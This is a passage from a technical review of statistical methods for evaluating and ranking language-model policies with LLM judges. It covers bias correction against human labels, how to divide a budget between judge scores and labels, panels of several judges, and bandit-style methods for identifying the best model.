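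Putting the responses in random order stops the bias from favouring any policy and needs no extra calls, but it adds noise. Asking the judge twice, once in each order, shows which verdicts are unstable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts which changed with the order were right 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for stable ones, so counting the unstable verdicts as ties loses almost no information. Asking twice doubles the number of calls, to 2,450 per prompt for all pairs of 50 policies.

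Pairwise comparisons can still favour long answers or the judge's own model family, and they don't always improve agreement. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between single and pairwise scoring. Many judges gave every response the same single score, which made all their pairs ties. When judges varied their scores, single scoring could be clearly better.

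Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than the other. A 60% win rate could come from small or large improvements, and a policy can beat all the others and still be too poor to deploy. A team that needs policy values as well as a ranking still has to collect single scores or oracle labels.

### Combining human and judge comparisons

Human comparisons avoid the judge's biases, but there are often too few to rank models precisely. Sargent and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29. Judge comparisons can narrow such sets if human comparisons are used to correct the judge's bias.

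Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, apply residual correction to win rates:

1. Estimate each model's win rate from a large number of judge comparisons, and correct it with a smaller sample that has both human and judge verdicts.
2. Compute a region that contains all the true win rates together with 95% confidence.
3. Count one model as better than another only if it has the higher win rate everywhere in the region, and build the rank sets from these results.

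They tested this on 12 models with votes from Chatbot Arena. Each run used 6,336 comparisons, with human votes for 990 of them, or 15 per pair of models. Rank sets from GPT-4's verdicts alone were narrow but often wrong. For 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, the most likely position differed from the position based on human votes for all 6,336 comparisons. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 of 12. Combining the 990 human votes with verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave better results than the human votes alone, but combining them with verdicts from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

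The region in the second step is very conservative. With 12 models, two win rates must differ by about 4.6 standard errors to count as different, while a Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs requires only 3.4. Sargent and colleagues instead calculate how large the biggest difference between any two models could be by chance. If all the estimates are equally precise, this lowers the threshold from 4.6 to about 3.3 standard errors, so detecting a given difference takes roughly half as much data.

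Their method, PP-Rank, also weights the judge separately for each pair of models, so it can rely on the judge where the judge predicts human votes well and ignore it elsewhere. The guarantee still holds when earlier results influence which pairs people compare next, as long as every pair keeps some minimum chance of selection. In simulations, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

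Both methods need human comparisons for every model. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a new model in the human ranking before anyone has voted on it. Its method uses older models to estimate how strongly each judge responds to differences that people notice, and how it is biased by features such as length and formatting. For example, if a judge responds half as strongly as people do on Bradley-Terry's log-odds scale and has no other bias, a 60% win rate with the judge corresponds to about 69% with people.

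On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated new models' scores more accurately than the competing methods. However, it assumes that what holds for the older models also holds for the new one. Zhou and colleagues also prove that extra judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the older models' human scores. If those scores rest on few votes, the new model's position will remain uncertain until people cast more votes.

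## Dividing the budget between judge scores and trusted labels

Every method of correcting a judge needs some trusted labels, so a team has to divide its budget between labels and judge scores. Landesberg and Narayan report that their split made judging 14 times cheaper than labelling every response, but a team could also save money by buying fewer labels and no judge scores.

### The 14-fold saving

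The plan in the running case costs $4.05 ($3.50 for judge scores and $0.55 for 250 labels). Labelling every response would cost $55.00, or 13.6 times as much. The saving grows with the number of policies that share the labels, from 8.8-fold for one policy to 15.5-fold for fifty, but it cannot exceed the ratio of a label's price to a judge score's, which is about 16.

The $4.05 excludes the labels needed to check transport. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which adds $0.44 to $1.76 for the other four policies. This raises the total to between $4.49 and $5.81 and reduces the saving to between 12-fold and 9.5-fold. They estimate that these checks add 10–20% to the cost, but that covers at most about 90 labels per policy, and 200 labels add 43%. They expect this cost to be spread over later evaluations, but each new candidate needs its own check.

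### The same money spent on labels

At $0.0022 per label, $4.05 buys about 1,840 oracle labels, or 368 for each of the five policies. The table compares spending all the money on labels with two ways of combining labels and judge scores. It assumes that every policy has the spread and correlation found in Sood's sample, and that the errors of different policies are independent.

| Plan for $4.05 | Prompts | Labels | Standard error of a value | Chance of misordering a gap of 0.02 |
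|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, 368 per policy | 368 | 1,840 | 0.012 | 12% |
| Judge scores, 50 labels per policy | 5,000 | 250 | 0.030 | 32% |
| Judge scores, 250 base labels reused | 5,000 | 250 | 0.013 | 4% |

For estimating values, the labels alone are slightly more precise than the recommended method, and they don't depend on transport. For ranking, the recommended method does better because all the policies share most of the calibration error. The 4% assumes, like the earlier calculation for raw averages, that the judge's errors are unrelated to which policy wrote the response. Under that assumption, the 5,000 scores are equivalent to about 760 labels per policy (5,000 × 0.39²). If transport holds exactly, the chance of misordering is practically zero.

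However, a small bias in the judge can eliminate this advantage. Under the same assumption, a true gap of 0.02 appears as a gap of only 0.0045 in the judge scores. If the judge favours the worse policy by 0.0014, or 0.14 points on its 100-point scale, buying only labels becomes the safer plan for ranking. No affordable transport test could detect a bias this small.

Generating responses also costs less under the label plan, which needs only 1,840 responses compared with 25,000 for the judge plan. If each response costs $0.001 to generate, the judge plan costs $29.05 in total. The same sum would generate and label about 1,800 responses per policy, which lowers the chance of misordering to 0.4%. Labels become the better choice for ranking once a response costs more than about $0.0002 to generate.

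The judge is worth using when human labels are expensive. At $2 a label, the recommended plan costs $503.50. Spending the same amount on labels alone would buy only 50 per policy, and ranking by those would put two policies 0.02 apart in the wrong order about a third of the time.

### Why 14 does not contradict the limit of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that judge scores can at most double the value of each trusted label when the team corrects each policy separately. In the running case, the judge increases that value by a factor of only 1.18.

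Most of the 14-fold saving comes from accepting less precise estimates. Labelling every response gives each policy's value a standard error of 0.003, while the $4.05 plan gives 0.013. Labelling 292 responses per policy without using a judge would also give 0.013 and would cost $3.21, a 17-fold saving. The judge plan costs $0.84 more for the same precision, so its saving is just under 14-fold.

The judge plan needs 250 labels where about 1,460 would otherwise be needed. Reusing the labels for five policies accounts for a factor of 5, and the judge's information about individual responses accounts for a factor of 1.17. The theorem limits only the factor of 1.17. The factor of 5 depends on transport, which the theorem does not assume, and the judge scores needed to achieve it cost six times as much as the labels.

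### The square-root rule

Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for the best ratio of labels to scores. Let n be the number of prompts, m the number of labels, and c_S and c_Y the prices of a score and a label. For one policy,

variance = σ_eval²/n + σ_cal²/m,

cost = c_S × n + c_Y × m.

The first variance term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from fitting the calibration map. An extra dollar spent on scores reduces the variance by σ_eval²/(c_S × n²), and an extra dollar spent on labels reduces it by σ_cal²/(c_Y × m²). The split is best when these are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Setting them equal gives

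m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ_cal²/σ_eval²).

Because of the square roots, if labels become four times as expensive, the ratio of labels to scores should halve. At the best split, calibration's share of the variance equals labels' share of the budget, so a team can check its split by comparing the two. In Landesberg and Narayan's example, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, calibration contributed about 90% of the estimated variance, but labels took only 44% of the budget for one policy, so the team should buy more labels.

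The 90% figure implies a variance ratio of 0.90 × 50 / (0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45. With a price ratio of 0.064, the rule gives

m/n = √0.064 × √0.45 ≈ 17%,

compared with the 5% they used. They explain that they chose 5% for its low cost and accepted lower precision.

Even a 17% share for labels is probably too low. The 90% figure comes from refitting the map without a fifth of the labels, and in the paper's coverage test with 5% labels, actual errors were about three times the size this method estimated. Correcting for that raises the variance ratio to nearly 5 and the best label share to about 55%. Sood's figures also suggest a larger share. With a straight-line map, σ_cal² is proportional to 1 − ρ² and σ_eval² to ρ², where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. At ρ = 0.39, the ratio is 5.6 and the best label share is about 60%.

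When P policies share the labels, each prompt needs P judge scores, so the rule becomes

m/n = √(P × c_S/c_Y) × √(σ_cal²/σ_eval²).

For five policies, Landesberg and Narayan's ratio of 0.45 means labeling 38% of the base responses. The larger ratios give more than 100%, so in those cases the team should label every base response. Any further labels would have to come from the other policies' responses, where they would also test transport.

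The rule minimizes the variance of one policy's estimated value, which is a different goal from choosing the best policy. The next table compares three ways to divide the same $4.05 between judge scores and trusted labels, under the same assumptions as before.

| Share of base responses labelled | Prompts | Labels | Standard error of a value | Chance of misordering a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
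| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 0.013 | 4% |
| 38% | 2,640 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 11% |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.006 | 18% |

In this calculation, spending more of the budget on labels halves the standard error but makes choosing the wrong policy four times as likely. A straight-line map from judge scores to labels never changes the order of the policies, so only the number of judge scores affects the ranking. Real labels can also reveal bias toward long answers or a failure of transport, but the rule does not include these benefits. A team should therefore use the rule to divide its budget when it plans to publish the policies' values. If it wants a ranking, it should first buy enough labels to check the leading policies for bias, then spend the rest on prompts.

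### When a judge is worth its price

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve a related problem for a single policy, with labels drawn at random from its own responses. The team scores every response with the cheap rater and labels a share of them, and the formula gives the cheapest share. Comparing the result with buying only labels shows when the judge saves money. With a calibrated judge and a price ratio c = c_S/c_Y, the correlation has to exceed

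2√c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.47 at the prices in the running case, and the judge's correlation of 0.39 is below it. If the expert charges $2, the threshold drops below 0.02, so almost any judge is worth using. The next table gives the best share to label and the cost, relative to buying only labels, of reaching a given precision.

| Correlation | Share to label, oracle at $0.0022 | Relative cost | Share to label, oracle at $2 | Relative cost |
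|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 60% | 104% | 2.0% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 79% | 0.9% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 44% | 0.4% | 20% |

Even if judge scores are free, the relative cost can't fall below 1 − ρ². A better judge lowers this limit, so it can be worth a much higher price when labels are expensive.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained to predict such verdicts. Their method reached an error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget needed when using expensive ratings alone.

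That result used a version that collects more labels where the cheap rater is likely to be wrong. The chance of labelling a response rises with the square root of the rater's expected squared error on it, and dividing each correction by that chance keeps the estimate unbiased. On the ordinary Arena prompts, this did only slightly better than random labelling because the rater's stated uncertainty varied little. It helped more when the researchers kept only the prompts on which the rater was most or least certain.

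### How many human reviews

Teams often start from a target precision rather than a budget. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a sample-size formula for that case. Suppose an evaluation with human reviews alone would need n* of them. If a judge rates N responses and people review a random n of those, residual correction reaches the same precision when

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N).

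Here ρ² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Suppose ρ² is 0.7 and a team wants the precision of 200 human reviews. With 2,000 judge ratings, it needs 65 reviews. If it can collect 100 reviews, it needs about 350 judge ratings, which Kim rounds up to 400.

As the number of judge ratings N grows, the number of reviews needed, n, approaches a floor of n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. With a weak judge, most of the reviews are still needed. For a target of n* = 100 reviews and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 only reduces the reviews needed from 95 to 92. With ρ² = 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25.

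In the running case, estimating a policy's value to within 0.02 takes about 500 labels. By the formula, adding 5,000 judge scores reduces that to about 430. The scores cost $0.70, and the 70 labels they save would cost $0.15 from GPT-5 or $140 from an expert at $2 per label.

The formula requires the reviewed responses to be a random sample of the policy's own responses. For a comparison of two policies, ρ² is again calculated from the differences between their ratings.

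Kim also suggests reviewing more responses where the judge is less reliable. If ρ² is 0.8 in one group of 500 responses and 0.3 in another, matching the precision of 200 reviews without judge scores takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second. That is 94 in total, compared with 101 if both groups are sampled at the same rate. The largest saving in Kim's examples was 12.9%, and with ρ² at 0.6 and 0.3 it was barely 2%, so this refinement is rarely worth much trouble.

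A larger risk is overestimating ρ² from a small pilot. If 50 labelled responses give a correlation of 0.39, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.60. A team with unlimited judge ratings could skip more than a third of its reviews if the true correlation is 0.60, but hardly any if it is 0.13. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

### More prompts or repeated ratings

A judge may give the same response a different score on a second call, so a team could also pay for several ratings of each response. The trade-off has the same form as for several responses per prompt. Let σ_p² be the variance between prompts, σ_e² the variance between repeated ratings of one response, and r the number of ratings per response. With M ratings in all, the variance of a policy's average score is

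(r × σ_p² + σ_e²)/M,

which is again smallest when r is 1.

Rating the same response more than once can be worthwhile if responses are expensive to generate. If a response costs g and a rating costs c_S, a second rating is worthwhile only when σ_e²/σ_p², the ratio of the judge's noise variance to the variance between prompts, exceeds 2c_S/g. At $0.001 per response and the running case's judge price, that ratio would have to be at least 28%.

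Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested repeated model calls on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge. Calling the model three times per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls where a pilot had found the most variation. That plan added new questions until none were left, then varied the prompt wording.

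In a second test, Messing had three judges rate 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and noise between repeated calls for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings and eight repeats of every call cut it by only a further 5% and took about 13 times as many calls.

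### Several judges

Messing's safety test suggests buying ratings from different judges rather than repeated ratings from one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this choice with 42 systems, nine judges and three ratings of each response by each judge. If J judges each rate n responses r times, the error variance of one policy's score, relative to the other policies, is

a/n + b/J + c/(nJ) + d/(nJr).

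Here a measures how much the policies' relative scores vary between prompts, b between judges, and c between combinations of prompt and judge, while d measures the noise in repeated ratings. The term b/J does not depend on the number of prompts, so adding prompts cannot reduce disagreement between judges about which policies are better.

On MT-Bench questions, Anand's results imply that a, b, c and d are about 0.29, 0.03, 0.27 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table uses these values to compare four ways of allocating 120 judge calls per policy.

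| Prompts | Ratings of each response | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | four by the same judge | 0.31 |
| 120 | one, always by the same judge | 0.26 |
| 30 | one by each of four judges | 0.20 |
| 120 | one, with four judges taking turns | 0.16 |

Anand's best plan for 120 calls is the third row. At every budget he examined, the best plan had each judge rate each response once, but he considered only plans in which every judge rates every response. The last row uses the method from *CyclicJudge* (2026), which rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses. A panel then needs no more calls than a single judge, although the team has to generate 120 responses per policy instead of 30. The same judge should score all the policies on a given prompt, so that a strict judge lowers all their scores together.

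The nine judges included an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, which exaggerates their disagreement. In a pool of six current judges, one was enough to meet Anand's reliability target on Arena-Hard, but MT-Bench still needed five. Changing the instructions can be cheaper than adding judges. Using MT-Bench's own grading template and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3, in a comparison on matched material with eight judges. In a smaller test with 11 systems, judges that compared responses in pairs agreed closely enough about the systems that one judge was enough.

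These calculations treat the average of many judges as the truth. If all the judges overrate markdown, adding more of them makes the scores more consistent but doesn't remove the bias. Anand checked this on summaries that experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's τ with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. In the running case, scoring everything with a second judge at the same price would cost $3.50. The same money would buy about 1,590 oracle labels, which can reveal a bias that the judges share.

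### When repeated ratings help

Repeated ratings are even less useful at a low temperature. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare pairs of responses, using 48 wordings of the instructions. At temperature 1, two identical calls to Qwen3.6 27B disagreed about 35% of the time. At temperature 0, they disagreed less than 1% of the time, but the estimated effect of the wording was almost five times as large. A team that rates the same response again at a low temperature will therefore learn more by changing the wording than by repeating the call.

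A team measuring judge noise should also check that its provider isn't returning saved responses. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned an identical saved response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Repeated ratings make more sense when each response needs its own accurate score, for example to choose which of several answers to show a user. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more ratings to the responses whose scores vary most, to limit the largest error on any response.

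Human ratings may also need more repetition, because raters can disagree about what counts as a good answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how to divide a budget between items and raters on datasets about toxicity and conversational safety. The best number of raters per item ranged from 9 to 100, depending on the dataset, the measure and the statistical model of the raters. If a policy's value is its average human rating, it is still better to spend on new prompts than on repeat ratings, as long as the team also draws on many different raters. A team that uses the majority opinion on each response as its oracle label needs several raters per response, and should include all of them in the cost of one label.

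## Spending the budget step by step on the leading candidates

All the plans so far fix the number of prompts for each policy in advance. A team can instead check the results as they arrive, stop scoring policies that are clearly behind, and spend the rest of the budget telling the leaders apart. Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each policy is an arm, and scoring one of its responses is a pull.

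Dropping a policy early also saves the cost of generating its remaining responses, which can be far more than the cost of judging them. Judging every response in the running example costs $3.50. A single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost up to $2,829, according to a figure cited in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026).

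### Fixed budget or fixed confidence

A *fixed-budget* method is designed to maximise top-1 accuracy for a set sum. A *fixed-confidence* method continues evaluating until the best policy can be identified with a chosen error rate, such as 5%, and is designed to keep the cost low. A team with $4.05 to spend needs a fixed-budget method, while a team that must be 95% sure before it replaces a working product needs a fixed-confidence one.

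Fixed confidence is expensive because the team doesn't know the gap in advance. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove a lower bound on its expected cost. At a 5% error rate, any valid method must collect, on average, at least 2.65 units of statistical evidence against every possibility in which a different policy is best. If the ratings of two policies differ by Δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ_d, each shared prompt supplies about Δ²/(2σ_d²) units against the possibility that the other policy is very slightly better. The bound then becomes

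average number of prompts ≥ 2.65 × 2σ_d²/Δ².

With Δ = 0.02 and σ_d = 0.2, that is 530 prompts. If the team knows that the gap is at least 0.02, about 270 are enough for 95% accuracy, so not knowing this roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, even for the best possible method.

### A measure of difficulty

The number of scores needed to separate a rival from the best policy is proportional to 1/Δ². Adding this up over all the rivals gives the usual measure of difficulty:

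H = Σ 1/Δᵢ².

An easy set of five policies might have values of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20. Its H is 100 + 44 + 25 + 3 = 172. For the harder set used earlier, with values of 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.20, H is 2,500 + 278 + 100 + 3 = 2,881, and the closest rival accounts for 87% of it.

H also shows when a step-by-step method can save money. Such a method must spend about 1/Δ² on each rival, and as much on the best policy as on its closest rival. An even split must give every policy as much as the closest rival needs. The requirements below are in relative units because the actual numbers also depend on σ_d and the error rate.

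| Gaps to the best policy | H | Step by step | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 | 172 | 272 | 500 |
| 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.60 | 2,881 | 5,381 | 12,500 |
| 0.02 for one rival, 0.20 for 48 others | 3,700 | 6,200 | 125,000 |
| 0.02 for all 49 rivals | 122,500 | 125,000 | 125,000 |

The saving is about twofold for the five-policy sets and twentyfold for a long list with only two serious contenders. If all fifty policies are close, there is no saving by this measure.

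*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) reports H for six real collections of models or prompts. It ranged from 966 for 154 models on AlpacaEval to 107,445 for 205 prompts on GSM8K. Removing the AlpacaEval winner, GPT-4 Turbo, raised H from 966 to 4,462 because the next-best model had closer rivals.

### Successive halving

*Successive halving* divides the budget equally across rounds. In each round, it has the surviving policies answer the same new prompts, then drops the worse half.

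Suppose a team has 2,400 scores to spend on eight policies. Policy A has a value of 0.80, B has 0.78 and the other six have 0.70, with σ_d = 0.2 for every pair. Halving eight policies down to one takes three rounds of 800 scores each.

| Round | Policies | New prompts for each | Total prompts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

The first round might give A an average of 0.79, B 0.80, and the others 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The team keeps the top four. B scores higher than A, which happens about 16% of the time with 100 prompts, but both survive. A would drop out only if at least four rivals beat it.

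The main risk is that B beats A in the final. The next table compares this risk with the risk under an even split, which gives every policy 300 prompts.

| Gap between A and B | Even split | Successive halving | All scores on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 9% | 4.2% |
| 0.002 | 43% | 40% | 36% |

With a gap of 0.02, an even split would need 5,600 scores to match the 0.4%. The last column gives a lower bound on the error of any method. It assumes the team knew from the start which two policies were leading, so that each could answer 1,200 prompts. Even knowing the leaders hardly helps when they are nearly tied.

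Successive halving also increases the effect of judge bias. If the judge favours B by 0.03 and the true gap is 0.02, B wins 81% of the time with an even split of the budget and 91% with successive halving.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) mentions two language-model methods that build on gradual elimination. TRIPLE (2024) adds a model that predicts each candidate's final performance, and SySRs (2026) uses similarities between the candidates' results.

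### UCB-E

UCB-E, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2010, never drops a policy for good. After every score, or every batch of scores, it computes an index for each policy,

index = average score + √(a/n),

where n is the policy's number of scores so far and a controls how much the method explores. The next score goes to the policy with the highest index. A policy can therefore receive more scores because it is doing well or because the team knows little about it. With a = 1, the indices might be:

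| Policy | Scores so far | Average | √(a/n) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| B | 64 | 0.78 | 0.125 | 0.905 |
| C | 25 | 0.68 | 0.200 | 0.880 |

B gets the next batch of 36 scores, although A has the higher average. If those scores average 0.75, B's overall average falls to 0.769 and its index falls to 0.869, so A gets the following batch.

A policy stops receiving scores once √(a/n) shrinks to roughly the size of its gap Δ, which takes about a/Δ² scores. With a = 1, a rival 0.60 behind gets about 3 scores, one 0.10 behind gets about 100, and one 0.02 behind gets about 2,500. These counts are the terms that make up H.

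Zhou and colleagues restate Audibert and Bubeck's guarantee for language models. For a budget of T scores and K policies, setting a to 25(T − K)/(36H) gives

chance of a wrong choice ≤ 2TK × exp(−(T − K)/(18H)).

The error falls exponentially as the budget grows, but the formula is little use for planning. A team doesn't know H beforehand, so it can't set a this way. The bound is also very loose. On the AlpacaEval data, it falls to 5% only at about 375,000 scores, three times as many as the 154 models and 805 instructions can produce.

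In practice, UCB-E and a variant that predicts missing scores did much better than this. Zhou and colleagues found the best candidate with 5–15% of the evaluations needed for a full comparison, while an even split sometimes needed at least 90%. A full comparison on AlpacaEval would have cost almost $800.

Their version draws new prompts separately for each policy, so two policies may have few prompts in common, and comparing them loses some of the benefit of shared prompts. A team could keep most of that benefit by giving every policy the prompts in the same random order.

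### Predicting scores that nobody has bought

Policies tend to find the same prompts hard, so a few scores for one policy can help to predict the rest. In the simplest case, every policy's scores are a fixed multiple of every other policy's:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.72 | predicted 0.48 | predicted 0.32 |

B scored 0.8 times as much as A on the first prompt, so its predicted score on each remaining prompt is 0.8 times A's. *Low-rank factorization* extends this idea. It gives each policy and each prompt a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a policy's list by a prompt's list term by term and summing the products reproduces the known scores. The same calculation then predicts the missing ones.

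Zhou and colleagues combined these predictions with UCB-E. They fitted the factorization many times, leaving out a random subset of the known scores each time, and used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. Their method picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate and tests it on the prompt with the most uncertain prediction. It worked best when the leading candidates were close, while plain UCB-E worked best when the winner was clear.

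The method treats predictions as if they were real scores, so a consistent error in the predictions for one policy biases its average. PULSE, the method that Tolochinsky and colleagues propose, applies the residual correction described earlier. Suppose that a benchmark has N questions and a model has yet to answer U of them. The model now answers a random batch of B from those U. PULSE then computes

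estimate = [earlier scores + λ × predictions for the U questions + (U/B) × (batch scores − λ × batch predictions)] / N,

where each term in the brackets is a sum and λ sets how much to trust the predictions.

For example, a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions and got 150 right. The predictions for the other 800 add up to 600. In a new batch of 64 from those 800, the model gets 44 right, while the predictions add up to 48. With λ = 1, the correction is (800/64) × (44 − 48) = −50, and the estimate is (150 + 600 − 50)/1,000 = 0.70. Adding the 194 correct answers to the predictions for the remaining 736 questions would instead give 0.746, because this counts the shortfall of four only once, although the shortfall suggests that the other predictions are also too high.

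A correction from one batch is noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from all of a model's batches. It lowers λ when earlier corrections suggest that the predictions are poor. The average weights every batch equally, so noisy early estimates count as much as later ones. Once a model has answered most of a benchmark, its plain accuracy can be more precise than this average.

### The PULSE experiment

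Tolochinsky and colleagues used right-or-wrong results for 4,400 models. One test used the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, and another used 9,500 questions from five other benchmarks. They used the older half of the models to estimate the numbers that describe each question, and the newer half as the candidates.

Each main test had 1,000 candidates. The researchers took the best model, chose as runner-up the model closest to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 behind it, and added the next 998 in order. They ran each method 500 times, in batches of 64 questions, and recorded how often it had found the best model at each point. All three methods chose the next model by the UCB-E index with a = 1 and differed only in how they estimated the averages:

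- plain UCB-E used only real scores;
- PULSE used corrected predictions;
- "naive pooling" filled the gaps with uncorrected predictions.

PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. Naive pooling did worst on both sets of questions, at every gap and throughout the budget, so using uncorrected predictions was worse than using none.

This seems to conflict with the earlier success of uncorrected predictions on hard problems. One likely reason is benchmark size. When a model has answered 640 of 12,000 questions, predictions make up 95% of the scores in its naive average, so even a small consistent error can exceed a gap of 0.01. Zhou and colleagues used about 800 to 1,500 questions, so the leaders could answer a large share of them. PULSE's question descriptions also came from older models, and different questions may be hard for newer ones.

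The best result, 46%, depends on having complete results from about 2,200 earlier models on the same questions, which few teams have for their own prompts. The researchers also removed every model between the winner and the chosen runner-up, which made the problem easier than it would be with an unaltered list. They graded all the responses with an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how well PULSE would work with a biased judge.

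### Why judge scores cannot guarantee the best choice

Ao and colleagues prove that no method based only on judge scores can guarantee finding the best policy, however many scores it uses. Their proof uses two policies that each receive a judge score of 0 on half their responses and 1 on the other half.

| | True label when the judge gives 0 | True label when the judge gives 1 | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
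| Policy A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the true labels of the two policies are swapped, the judge scores stay the same but B is now the better policy. Any rule that uses only judge scores must choose the same way in both cases, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The proof allows any relation between scores and labels. It doesn't apply if a team assumes the judge is similarly biased on every policy, but that assumption can't be confirmed from the scores.

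Labels solve the problem only if the team accounts for how it chose them. A team might naturally send low-scoring responses to human reviewers more often. Suppose it reviews half of policy A's responses with a judge score of 0 and a tenth of those with a score of 1. The average label is then

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.33,

far below the true 0.6, and more reviews would not change it. The remedy is to record the probability π with which each response goes to review, and to use

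corrected score = judge score + (label − judge score)/π

for reviewed responses and the judge score alone for the rest. On A's low-scoring responses, the corrected score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the half that people review and 0 for the others, which averages to the correct 0.2. Every response needs some chance of review, because the team would otherwise never learn how wrong the judge is on that kind of response.

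Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB, repeatedly evaluates the current leader and its strongest challenger, the policy with the highest upper confidence limit among the rest. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they report that it chose the right system for sorting customer-support tickets in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by about 90%. In simulations, reviewing more where the judge was less reliable roughly halved the total cost compared with a uniform review rate.

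In the November version, none of 1,000 simulated runs with four policies had stopped after 2,000 rounds, although the confidence intervals were valid throughout. The runs continued because the formula gives very wide intervals. With four policies, a 5% error rate and a minimum review rate of 10%, the correction has a margin of ±1.8 after 1,000 evaluations of a policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if people review every response, the margin is ±0.15, so the stopping rule is far too cautious to separate policies whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

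*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides tighter intervals that remain valid however often the team checks them, though it estimates a single average rather than a ranking. On Chatbot Arena data, its method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 1,100 for the next-best method. A team that won't use the freedom to stop at any time is better off fixing its sample size in advance, because an ordinary 95% interval of that width would then need at most about 385 random labels.

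A simpler plan is to use the judge to pick the finalists and buy labels only for them. In the successive-halving example, a bias of 0.03 toward B would not matter as long as the judge still ranked A and B above the other six. If the labels also have σ_d = 0.2, labelling both finalists on the same 270 prompts would then identify the better one 95% of the time. At $2 a label, this costs $1,080, compared with $4,320 for labelling all eight policies on those prompts.

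### Labelling the prompts that can change the ranking

Sometimes one label can score every policy. If the task is to identify what a customer wants, for example, one human label shows which policies interpreted the request correctly. Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 banking requests with four policies, each a combination of model and instructions, whose accuracies ranged from 86% to 95%. All four gave the same answer on 338 requests, so labels for those requests could not affect the ranking.

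They compared three ways of choosing which requests to label, stopping when they were confident enough that the chosen system was within one percentage point of the best. Sampling from all the requests took 222 labels on average. Sampling only from the 47 disagreements took 28, and choosing among the disagreements adaptively took 24. Most of the reduction therefore came from keeping only the disagreements, a simple filter that any team can apply to short answers.

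Longer answers are rarely identical, so Select-LLM measures how similar they are. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, start by giving every model the same probability of being the best. For each unlabelled prompt they compute

expected agreement = Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ × Pₖ × (similarity of answers j and k),

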